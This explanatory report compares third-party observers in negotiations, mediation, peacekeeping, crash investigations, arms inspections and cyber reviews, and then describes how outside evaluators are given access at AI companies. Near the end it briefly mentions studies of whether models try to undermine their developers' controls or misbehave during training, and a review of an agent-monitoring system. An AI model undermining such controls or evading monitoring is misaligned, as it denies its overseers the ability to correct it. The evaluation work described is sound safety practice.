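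Wanting to look skilled can have the same effect as wanting to look loyal. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, employers do not know how well their negotiators can judge what the other side will accept. When employers can watch the bargaining, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled, which makes delay or failure more likely. Private talks are more efficient in this model, but employers still see the final outcome. Like the trade evidence, the model supports keeping the talks private but not the outcome.

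A tougher negotiator does not always cause deadlock, because the opponent may adjust. In the model in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who watch the talks can end them after a rejected offer. The opponent then has more to lose by rejecting an offer and is less likely to do so. The watched negotiator becomes more aggressive, partly because aggression is more likely to succeed. An audience that can end the talks may therefore shift the terms of a deal in its own favour.

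These models concern people who answer to their audience. A company's engineers have less reason to perform for an academic observer who has no influence over them, unless the observer's notes will reach someone who does. The same researcher might affect two companies quite differently, depending on whether each company's executives and customers will read about who conceded what.

### Facts that both sides accept

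In the trade illustration, the complainant and the defendant both put the complainant's chance of winning at 60%, which left room for a deal between 50 and 70. If the complainant instead put its chance at 75% and the defendant put it at 45%, no offer would satisfy both, because after costs of 10 each the complainant would expect 65 from a ruling and the defendant would expect to lose 55. If an outsider then convinced them that 60% was right, the original room for a deal would return, even though neither side had become more generous.

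During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American official Robert Gates met leaders on both sides, shared findings from American intelligence and war games, and told them that neither country would gain from a war. He could help because the United States had information of its own.

Many mediators do not give disputants credible new information. The disputants usually know more about their own forces and intentions than any visitor does. A mediator who wants peace above all also has a reason to exaggerate the harm fighting would do, so each side may discount what it hears. An observer does better when it can examine evidence directly and neither side thinks it prefers a particular answer.

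Joint AI evaluations could suit this role better than wars do. Each company knows its own model and test results but may not see the other's logs, so an outsider with access to both sets could know more about a disputed score than either company. If the logs show that one team left a safeguard on by mistake, the two sides can correct the score without arguing over motives. The same evidence can also worsen a dispute by showing that one side was at fault, and the other may then ask for more than a corrected score.

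### When the mediator's influence fades

Unlike an observer, a mediator may add promises or pressure of its own. Research on mediation is still useful here because it follows agreements after the outsider's role shrinks. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied international crises between 1918 and 2001 and found that mediation helped the two sides settle in the short run, but the resulting agreements were less durable.

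Beardsley's explanation is that a mediator can create artificial incentives to sign. A government may accept terms because a powerful country is offering aid or applying pressure. Later, that country turns to other matters and the government's own demands change, so the terms no longer suit it. Political scientists call this a time inconsistency problem. *The mediation dilemma*, a later book by Beardsley, extends the argument with two data sets and several historical cases, including mediation by Henry Kissinger and Jimmy Carter.

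Mediators do not choose crises at random, which complicates the comparison. They may take on the hardest cases, but that alone cannot explain why mediated crises produce less durable agreements. Harder cases should also produce fewer agreements, and Beardsley found that mediated crises produced more in the short run.

A subtler selection effect could make mediated agreements look less durable. For example, if 40 of 100 crises end in an agreement without help, and 10 of those agreements collapse, the failure rate is 25%. If a mediator then secures 20 more agreements in crises that would otherwise have had none, and 12 of these collapse, the overall failure rate rises to 37%. The mediator has not weakened any of the original 40 agreements, and the number that last has risen from 30 to 38. Beardsley makes the stronger claim that a mediated agreement is less durable than one the same sides would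 have reached alone, but nobody can observe that alternative agreement.

Under either explanation, an agreement that two companies sign on the last afternoon of an AI review because a respected outsider is waiting may not reflect what either is prepared to do a month later.

### Observers who stay after a ceasefire

Civil wars are a harsh test of whether people keep agreements, because a rebel army that gives up its weapons may be helpless if the government breaks its word. Barbara Walter's *Committing to Peace* therefore argues that the two sides need credible guarantees as well as a resolution of the issues behind the war. Walter found that talks almost always succeeded when a third party enforced or verified the transition after the treaty, and that combatants almost always returned to war when none did.

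This pattern held regardless of the combatants' initial goals, ideology or ethnicity, which makes it less likely that third parties were simply helping in the easiest cases. Third parties may still have offered help mainly to combatants who seemed serious about peace. The finding also covers enforcement and verification together, so it cannot show what an observer achieves without force.

*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) addresses both problems more directly. It compares the aftermath of civil wars with and without peacekeepers. It first examines where international personnel tend to go, then controls for factors that might affect both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping the peace. Without those controls, a mission sent to a country where peace was already likely would get credit for it, and a mission sent to a desperate case would look like a failure.

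According to GSDRC's summary, *Does peacekeeping keep peace?* compared 115 civil wars, 41 of which had international personnel afterwards. Peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than 55% overall. The reduction was about 86% for traditional peacekeeping missions and about 81% for observer missions, which are usually unarmed.

If ceasefires without outsiders have a 10% chance of collapsing each year, about 41% of them would fail within five years. Cutting the annual risk by 55% would lower the five-year failure rate to about 21%, and cutting it by 81% would lower it to about 9%.

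Fortna's controls can only adjust for differences that researchers can measure, and armies' private intentions do not appear in a data set. Two armies tired of war may be more willing to admit observers and also less likely to resume fighting. The separate figure for observer missions needs extra caution, because the 41 deployments are divided among several types of mission and few can have been observer missions.

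Governments may send unarmed observers where both sides are already cooperating and troops where they expect trouble, so the 86% and 81% figures also don't show that soldiers add almost nothing. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and the duration of post-civil conflict peace*, argue that comparing the presence and absence of missions gives planners little guidance, and that the number and type of personnel affect how long peace lasts. *Cut Short?* points out that most UN operations go to conflicts that are still active, and its argument concerns large deployments of troops. An observer mission that works after fighting stops may do little before then.

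Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping* also examines where peacekeepers go before estimating their effect. It finds that, other things being equal, they help peace last longer after wars between states too.

Unarmed observers can influence armies because many ceasefires fail through suspicion as well as deliberate attack. If shots cross the line at night, each commander must guess whether they came from a nervous patrol or were the start of an offensive. An observer who visits both positions by morning can give both commanders the same account. The observer cannot stop a deliberate attack, but can report which side was responsible to governments that can withhold aid or send help. A side planning to break the ceasefire has to expect this.

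Publicizing a small breach can backfire. A commander might ignore a stolen truck that nobody else knows about, but find that harder after a public report. An observer may therefore calm a dispute more effectively by telling both sides what it has found and allowing a short time for correction before publishing.

### When an observer is likely to calm a dispute

An observer's effect on negotiators depends heavily on what the observer stands to gain. Observers who share in one side's success, like the viewers in the coalition game, give that side's negotiators a reason to hold out. Negotiators have less reason to posture when both sides chose the observer, neither side can reward the observer for a favourable account, and the observer has no influence over the negotiators' careers.

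An observer's usefulness also depends on the kind of disagreement. If two companies dispute whether a test ran with the agreed settings, an observer that can inspect the settings can help. It helps much less when both companies know what happened and are arguing over who should pay for the damage. Its main effect may then be to make conceding first more embarrassing.

An observer can reduce the drawbacks of being watched by establishing the facts first and then staying away while the companies draft, as the trade evidence suggested. If it will publish an account, the companies should know beforehand that the account will cover the results and not who gave way during drafting. They can then change their positions without having to defend the change.

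After the agreement, the observer needs something specific to check. A promise to "improve monitoring" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has broken it. If the company promises to repeat a particular test by 1 March and give the observer the raw results, the other side has a reason to wait instead of going to the press. The observer also has to be there on 1 March, and someone with more power, such as a regulator or a large customer, has to care whether the test took place.

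## Observer roles in accident investigation and arms inspection

An observer can do more to calm a dispute when everyone knows beforehand what the observer may see and whom the observer may tell. Air accident investigators and arms inspectors work under written rules on both points, and people who want similar powers over AI companies often cite these rules as examples to follow.

Most of the people admitted under these rules have a stake in the outcome. A crash investigation includes engineers from the company that built the aircraft, and the observer at a chemical weapons inspection would represent the government that made the accusation. The rules are mainly a way to use these people's extensive knowledge despite that stake.

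### Which countries take part in a crash investigation

Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, known as the Chicago Convention, governs crash investigations that involve more than one country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted it in 1951. The thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), contains standards, which countries must follow unless they notify ICAO of a difference, and advisory recommendations.

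The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and any court case must be separate from the investigation. The investigating authority must be independent of the country's aviation regulator.

The country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation, but it can delegate all or part of the work to another country that agrees. If the aircraft comes down in international waters, the country where it is registered leads.

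Suppose an airliner registered in Ireland and leased to a Spanish airline crashes in Kenya, killing several Canadian passengers. The aircraft was designed in France and assembled in Germany. Kenya leads the investigation. Ireland, Spain, France and Germany may each appoint an accredited representative, an official who takes part on the country's behalf. These representatives can bring advisers, including people proposed by the airline, the designer and the assembler, so the companies can take part under the supervision of a government official.

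Accredited representatives can visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and help read the flight recorders. They can also attend the meetings at which investigators discuss causes and recommendations, but Kenya's investigator-in-charge stays in control of the investigation throughout. In return for this access, the representatives and their advisers must share all the relevant information they have, and they cannot disclose the investigation's progress or findings without Kenya's consent.

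Canada has fewer rights. It may send an expert to visit the scene, follow the investigation's progress, see facts that Kenya has approved for public release and receive the final report. Annex 13 does not entitle the expert to examine the wreckage or comment on the draft. The expert is close to a silent observer, even though Canada may care more about the result than Germany does, because Annex 13 gives the most access to countries that can explain how the aircraft was built, maintained and flown. If Canada supplied information, facilities or experts at Kenya's request, it could also appoint an accredited representative, though Kenya could limit that representative to the matters on which Canada helped.

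The country in charge of an investigation may also do nothing. In that case, a recommendation in Annex 13 allows the country of registry to ask to take over, followed in order by the countries of the operator, designer and manufacturer. If the country in charge does not reply within 30 days, the requesting country should start work with whatever information it has. It does not necessarily gain the right to visit the site or examine the wreckage, so the country holding the evidence still has most of the power.

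### How Annex 13 handles dissent

Before publishing, the lead country sends a draft to the other participating countries, which usually have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. The lead country must then either amend the report to include the substance of their comments or, if a commenting country prefers, append the comments. Appended comments can cover only technical points on which the countries could not agree, not wording.

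In the example, France cannot block Kenya's report, but Kenya must append France's technical objection if France asks. The investigation can finish without agreement, and readers can compare the two explanations. Without this rule, one country could delay the report or force its authors to use a vague sentence.

The dispute over EgyptAir Flight 990 shows that an investigation can continue despite an unresolved disagreement. The aircraft crashed in the Atlantic off Massachusetts in October 1999. Egypt, where it was registered, had the right to lead the investigation because the crash happened in international waters, but it delegated the investigation to the United States. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs, while Egyptian investigators argued for a mechanical failure. Jim Hall, who chaired the American agency during the investigation,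 told PBS that the Egyptian authorities might present a different view and that the public would be able to see all the facts.

A lead country should publish its report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise it must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. If it publishes neither within a reasonable time, another participating country can ask to release its own statement on the safety issues. If that country gets no reply within 30 days, it should release the statement after coordinating with the other participants. This is only a recommendation, and the lead country can still block the statement by refusing the request.

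Annex 13 contains no penalty for a country that breaks these rules, but countries have a practical reason to cooperate. A country that leads one investigation may need another's help after one of its own airliners crashes abroad.

### The American party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It handles about 2,000 aviation cases and 500 others each year with about 400 employees, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. It supplements its staff by bringing in companies and other organisations as "parties".

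The parties to an NTSB investigation are organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and which can supply technical staff, so most of them are not outsiders. The NTSB is the outside investigator. It has its own staff, can enter an accident site and can issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. If a group of AI companies copied the party system without such an investigator, only interested organisations would take part.

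The investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. According to NTSB guidance, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, has a right to take part in aviation cases, and a company cannot appeal being left out. Each participant must have relevant expertise. Where feasible, companies must also send people who were not directly involved in the accident, under the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw. Consultants from outside the parties can join only in extremely rare circumstances.

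Lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives cannot take part in NTSB investigations. Every party representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which includes a promise to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. A lawyer for either side would have reason to look for evidence that helps a client, and engineers might say less in front of one. Corporate executives without the relevant technical expertise cannot take part either. NTSB guidance (2024) also bars parties' lawyers and communications staff from the evening progress meetings.

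Federal law supports this separation by keeping the NTSB's report out of evidence in damages suits. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, argues that this encourages full disclosure, because claimants have to establish the same facts in another way. The protection is partial, since facts gathered during an investigation can later be used in court, and party representatives agree that their organisations will not claim legal privilege over information they receive by taking part.

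Because claimants are excluded from the investigation, experts working for the victims' families have to wait until the NTSB releases its factual records, while a manufacturer's engineers can examine a broken part within days. The manufacturer may not use its place in the investigation to prepare for a lawsuit, but its engineers will still know what they saw if the families sue.

### Who writes the findings

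Parties have the most influence over the factual record. The NTSB assigns their specialists to working groups, for example on the engines or the flight recorders, each led by an NTSB investigator. Each group writes field notes together, and every member signs them before leaving the scene. A member who still disagrees after discussion signs and writes a specific objection beside the disputed passage. The group leader then drafts a factual report and sends it to the members for comment, but does not need their agreement.

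NTSB staff analyse the facts of an accident without the parties. The NTSB explained in 2012 slides that its neutrality is important for an unbiased analysis. A party can submit proposed findings and safety recommendations in writing, with copies to the other parties, and the NTSB places them in the public file. The five-member Board then determines the probable cause at a public meeting, where the parties cannot address the Board. They can petition the Board to reconsider after the final report comes out.

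Annex 13 is more permissive at this stage and lets accredited representatives join the discussion of causes. This is partly because these representatives are government officials, whereas an NTSB party may be the company whose mistake caused the crash.

Under NTSB rules, a party that reviews its own procedures after an accident must tell the investigator-in-charge about the review and hand over its findings. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of METR and Redwood's work. Under a similar rule, they could have asked what OpenAI's own investigation had found.

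Companies also gain from taking part, because they learn about a dangerous defect early. In 2022, crash investigators found that a missing or badly installed lock ring might cause other DHC-3 aircraft, a small propeller plane, to go out of control. Within a week of the NTSB's urgent recommendation, the FAA ordered operators to inspect their aircraft. The NTSB's chair recounted this in *On FAA Reauthorization* (2023) and credited the investigative process, including the party system, for the quick fix. The case shows that the NTSB can act on a finding before finishing its report, though one example cannot show that an investigation without parties would have been slower.

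### What parties may not publish

Until the Board adopts its final report, only the NTSB can release information from the investigation, and parties cannot speculate publicly about the cause. Participants also need permission to share what they learn with colleagues who are not working on the case, though this restriction normally ends when the fact-finding does. A manufacturer that needs to warn its customers about a hazard first sends a draft to the investigator-in-charge.

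The NTSB wants to prevent a company from shaping public opinion with selected facts while competitors and victims have to stay silent. The drawback is that a party may have to leave a damaging account unanswered for months.

#### Tesla, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla, which became a party to the investigation, soon released crash data. On 1 April, an NTSB spokesman said that the agency was unhappy with the release. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied the next day that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately and that the NTSB was only an advisory body, according to Fortune's timeline (2018).

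NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt explained the rules to Musk by telephone on 6 April, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. On about 10 April, Tesla speculated about the cause in another statement. Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that the agency had revoked Tesla's party status, and confirmed it the next day in a letter published by the NTSB (2018).

KTVU's *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party* described the agency's action as unusual. Tesla gave a different account of its departure. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the company withdrew to pre-empt its removal, which left it free to share information that could influence the public.

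The penalty applied only to the Mountain View investigation. Sumwalt's letter said that the agency expected to keep working with Tesla on two others, a January 2018 crash near Culver City and a 2017 battery fire near Lake Forest. Expulsion also released Tesla from the agreement that had restricted what it could say publicly.

#### Boeing, 2024

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit opening, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 flying from Portland, Oregon. Two days later, Boeing signed the party agreement for the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. In March, the board reminded the company to protect investigative information.

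On 25 June, a Boeing executive gave a media briefing that included unpublished information and speculation about possible causes. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing that some of the information was either wrong or new to the investigators. The agency also complained that Boeing's chief engineer had ruled out design and manufacturing as causes of a separate incident on a Southwest Airlines flight, which it was still investigating.

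The NTSB considered expelling Boeing but chose a narrower punishment. Boeing remained a party and still had to follow the rules, but it lost access to the information the investigation produced. The NTSB would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing on 6 and 7 August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question participants. The agency also informed the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an earlier deferred prosecution agreement, according to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing said it deeply regretted some of its comments, Swezey reported in *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*.

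Boeing's punishment had one advantage over Tesla's, because Boeing lost a benefit of taking part but kept its duties. This suggests separating benefits from duties in an AI review agreement, so that a company that breaks the terms can lose access to the outsiders' working papers but must still preserve its logs and answer questions.

Neither case shows that the rules deter companies. Tesla issued its second statement within days of the call with Sumwalt, and Boeing held its briefing three months after a written reminder. But the NTSB could continue its investigations without either company's goodwill because it had subpoena power and its own staff.

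### Parties with a stake in the result

Jim Hall, who chaired the NTSB from 1994 to 2001, asked the RAND Corporation to review the party system after several difficult investigations. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, he said he wanted the public to remain confident in the quality and independence of the agency's work.

Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) found in *Safety in the Skies* that the system worked well in most circumstances but contained inherent conflicts of interest. A finding against an airline or manufacturer can damage its reputation and guide the lawyers suing it. As the potential losses from a major crash grew, parties had more reason to protect themselves.

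A party can distort an investigation without lying if it answers every question truthfully but volunteers nothing that investigators failed to ask about. Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, a review of the RAND report for an air disaster group, emphasised that NTSB investigators must know what to ask and be able to judge the answer. This is harder for an agency that is short of specialists, and RAND also criticised the NTSB's training, equipment and facilities.

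RAND recommended that the NTSB make outside consultants and academics an integral part of the party process and draw more on government laboratories. Kahl reported that RAND also suggested letting claimants petition for reconsideration when a lawsuit uncovers new evidence.

The NTSB adopted only part of this. By 2006, it had formal agreements with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories and routinely consulted academics, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). But these experts mostly stayed in a supporting role and were less involved than manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions.

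The NTSB replies to this kind of criticism that the party system is the most effective way to investigate major accidents and that interested organisations help only with the facts. In a 2024 letter to Boeing, it repeated that no outside organisation takes part in the analysis. This answers the charge that companies write the conclusions but does not fully answer RAND's concern, since the NTSB's analysts can work only with facts that somebody has brought to them.

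Parties can also try to influence the Board later. American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001 after its tail fin broke off. Ellen Engleman Conners, then the NTSB's chair, said that American Airlines and the manufacturer, Airbus, put intense pressure on Board members over the final report. She said the lobbying had delayed the investigation but not changed its result.

The Board nevertheless split over the report. A majority reversed the order in which staff had listed the contributing factors, giving more weight to the rudder system's design and less to the airline's pilot training. Two members objected that this played down the training. The argument for the change was that the new safety recommendations addressed the design problems, while the agency had already issued its recommendations on training. The Congressional Research Service accepted that the change might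 have been justified, but warned that the public could suspect lobbying. Because the Board must hold such discussions in public and the dissenters explained their vote, outsiders could at least see what the members disagreed about.

### The accuser's observer at a chemical weapons inspection

Arms control treaties assign the observer a narrower role. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors to check declared sites. Article IX also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The treaty's administrator, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), would carry it out. The inspected government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three quarters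 of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The government that requested the inspection may propose an observer, either one of its own nationals or someone from a third member country. Under the convention, the inspected government should accept the observer as a rule, but it may refuse. If it does, the inspection goes ahead without the observer, and the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report.

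An admitted observer can travel to the edge of the site, keep in touch with the requesting government's embassy, and recommend lines of inquiry. The inspectors keep the observer informed of their findings and decide how much weight to give the advice. The observer can enter the site only as far as the inspected government allows.

The inspectors' access is limited too. Under a procedure called managed access, the inspected government can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

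Suppose inspectors want to know whether a factory is making nerve agent, and the factory also makes paint by a secret process. Its managers could cover the paint machinery and let the inspectors test a sample for nerve agent and its breakdown products. The inspectors would get their answer without learning the paint formula. AI companies face a similar problem when an evaluator needs to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, but not how the company trained it.

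A government that refuses an observer is penalized only by having the refusal recorded in a report, but this prevents it from refusing quietly. The parties to a joint AI evaluation could easily adopt the same rule by agreeing to name, in their published report, any proposed observer whom a company turned away.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the rule on observers has never been tested in a real case. The OPCW and its members have rehearsed the procedure. Rehearsals can expose problems with timetables, equipment and instructions, but they cannot show whether a government with something to hide would admit an observer, or whether the observer's presence would make the accuser more willing to accept a finding of innocence.

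No government has requested a challenge inspection. Supporters can argue that this is because the threat of one deters cheating, but governments may also avoid the procedure because a mistaken accusation would embarrass them or invite retaliation. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to confirm what substance had been used, but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

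### The nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a very similar observer role. A member that suspects a secret nuclear test could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and, if the inspected government consents, send an observer. That government would have to accept or refuse the observer within 12 hours of the inspection's approval, and inspectors would record a refusal in their report. The treaty allows no more than three observers, even if several countries join in the request, and also provides for managed access.

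It is harder to start an inspection under this treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to vote in favour, so an inspection would fail if too many governments abstained, whereas abstentions under the chemical treaty help an inspection go ahead.

The test ban treaty is not yet in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. No government can yet invoke the observer role, so it has even less of a record than its chemical counterpart. The treaty's future inspectors held a large field exercise in Jordan in 2014.

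### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an American attempt to bring something like the NTSB to computer security. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after hackers entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. It began work in February 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security, with 15 members from government agencies and private companies.

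The cyber board's mixed membership brought in people who understood both intelligence and commercial software, but gave industry a much larger role than the NTSB does. NTSB parties help establish facts and leave the analysis to the agency, while the board's private members helped decide the findings, even though their employers might compete with the company under review or sell it services.

The board dealt with such conflicts by having members recuse themselves from cases in which they had an interest. When it reviewed a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China, its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, did not take part, and Dmitri Alperovitch acted in her place. Recusal protects a review's credibility, but the review loses someone who may know the technology well. It is also harder to apply in a small industry where most experts work for a competitor,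 a customer or a supplier.

In its April 2024 report on Microsoft, the board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited power to demand evidence, but Congress did not do so.

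The board continued its work after its most unwelcome finding, and in late 2024 it began reviewing Chinese hackers' intrusions into American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's, before the review was finished.

The dismissal covered many committees at once, so it is not evidence that Microsoft or any other company caused the board's downfall. The board depended on an executive order and on members the department could dismiss, and no statute protected it when the government changed.

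### What the survivors have in common

The table compares the four arrangements, treating the two treaty observer roles as one.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Powers of those admitted | Penalty for breach | Years in use | What tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | Annex to the Chicago Convention | See evidence, join discussions of cause, append technical dissent | None in the annex | Since 1951 | Rival explanations of crashes, such as EgyptAir 990 |
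| NTSB party system | US statute and regulations | Help establish facts and propose findings; the Board decides | Loss of party status or of access | Decades; the agency dates from 1967 | Tesla in 2018, Boeing in 2024, lobbying over Flight 587 |
| Treaty observers | Chemical Weapons Convention; test ban treaty | Watch and advise inspectors, with the host's consent | A host's refusal goes into the report | Chemical role available since 1997 but never used; test ban not in force | Exercises only |
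| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Decide findings, but not compel evidence | None for companies that declined to help | February 2022 to January 2025 | The Microsoft review, then a change of government |

One difference between the aviation arrangements and the cyber board is that the aviation arrangements have a legal basis that is harder to cancel. A minister cannot abolish Annex 13, and only Congress can repeal the NTSB's statute. The statute did not prevent Trump from removing the agency's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, but the NTSB continued to investigate accidents.

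Second, people use the aviation rules regularly. The NTSB handles thousands of cases a year, so companies know what participation involves and expect to meet the same investigators again. The cyber board, by contrast, completed three reviews in three years. The treaty observers are not used regularly either, despite their strong legal basis.

Some features that look important do not distinguish the arrangements that lasted from the cyber board. Annex 13 has lasted without penalties and while letting interested countries discuss causes. Both aviation arrangements avoid assigning legal blame, but so did the cyber board.

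These comparisons cannot prove why an arrangement lasts. Only three of the four have a record of real use, and with so few cases, a list of features can easily include one that matches the outcomes by coincidence. If each feature had a 50% chance of being present in each arrangement, any one feature would have a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in both survivors and not in the cyber board. With ten independent features, the chance that at least one fits this pattern is about 74%.

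The two surviving cases are not independent either, because the NTSB carries out the United States' duties under Annex 13 and both cover aviation. Cooperation may have been easier in aviation from the start, because a crash is hard to hide and airlines and manufacturers lose business when passengers are afraid to fly. Perhaps companies' willingness to cooperate made strong rules possible, and those rules would not have lasted in an industry that could keep its accidents private.

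## Setting an outsider's terms in AI testing

Treaties and statutes settle in advance what air accident investigators may see and publish. In AI testing, the outsider and the company negotiate these terms each time. They have to agree on who will do the work, what it covers, which records and staff the outsider can access, who supervises the visitors, and what happens to the report. Generous terms on one point can be of little use without the others, since an outsider with full freedom to publish may not have had enough access to find anything worth publishing.

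### Joint tests

OpenAI and Anthropic needed few terms when they tested each other's models in 2025. The models were already public, so neither company had to open its offices or internal records, and each published its own results. Each also knew that the other was writing about it, which gave both a reason to be accurate but also to be gentle. No outsider was there to notice if either left something out.

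Governments have run joint tests without needing a company's permission. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, completed its first round. Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They wanted to learn how differences in method change a score, so they were examining their own methods as much as the model. Members that did no testing could learn from the results without having their own methods examined, much like silent observers. More members ran tests themselves in the 2025 rounds.

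Downloadable models give outsiders the most freedom, since there is nobody to negotiate with. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the nonprofit's past evaluations and marks those it did in partnership with the developer. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that release their models for download, without the companies' involvement. But outsiders working this way cannot see how the developer trained the model or uses it internally.

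METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 needed much more elaborate terms, because it covered unreleased models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR received access to these models and non-public information about how each company used and monitored them. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but only as a notice, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

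Until a company had approved some non-public information for the report, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would not say that it had taken part. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose that 40 companies joined such an exercise, 10 had a serious problem, and 5 of those 10 withdrew. Readers would see 35 companies, of which 5, or 14%, had a serious problem, when the true figure was 25%. The report would give too favourable a picture even if every statement in it were accurate.

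METR disclosed other compromises. The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stood by its conclusions and called the terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval. But it acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

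### Anthropic's three tiers

Embedded evaluators need more detailed terms because they work among staff and can come across things that nobody meant to show them. Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October 2026, and CNA described its three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

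SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has a team of six with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

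The tiers work as a kind of probation. Anthropic told Reuters, in a story The Indian Express carried, that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked and established a working relationship. A new evaluator is more likely to misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret. But Anthropic decides who moves up, which gives a new evaluator a reason to write a mild first report, and its right to approve reports means the public may never see a harsh one.

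Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* noted that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI tried out embedded evaluation before it announced a scheme. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public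 got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, although both organisations expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced four assessors with separate tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' rules and controls. Its team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training does not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

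METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. METR can choose what to investigate within that run and how. A second task, testing OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope when OpenAI announced the work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will start a six-week pilot in December. It will assess the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That makes Goodfire closer to a technical adviser than to an outside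 investigator.

### Who chooses the people

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. A company knows which organisations can handle its systems safely, and an evaluator it already knows can start quickly. But experts have questioned the independence of evaluators chosen this way.

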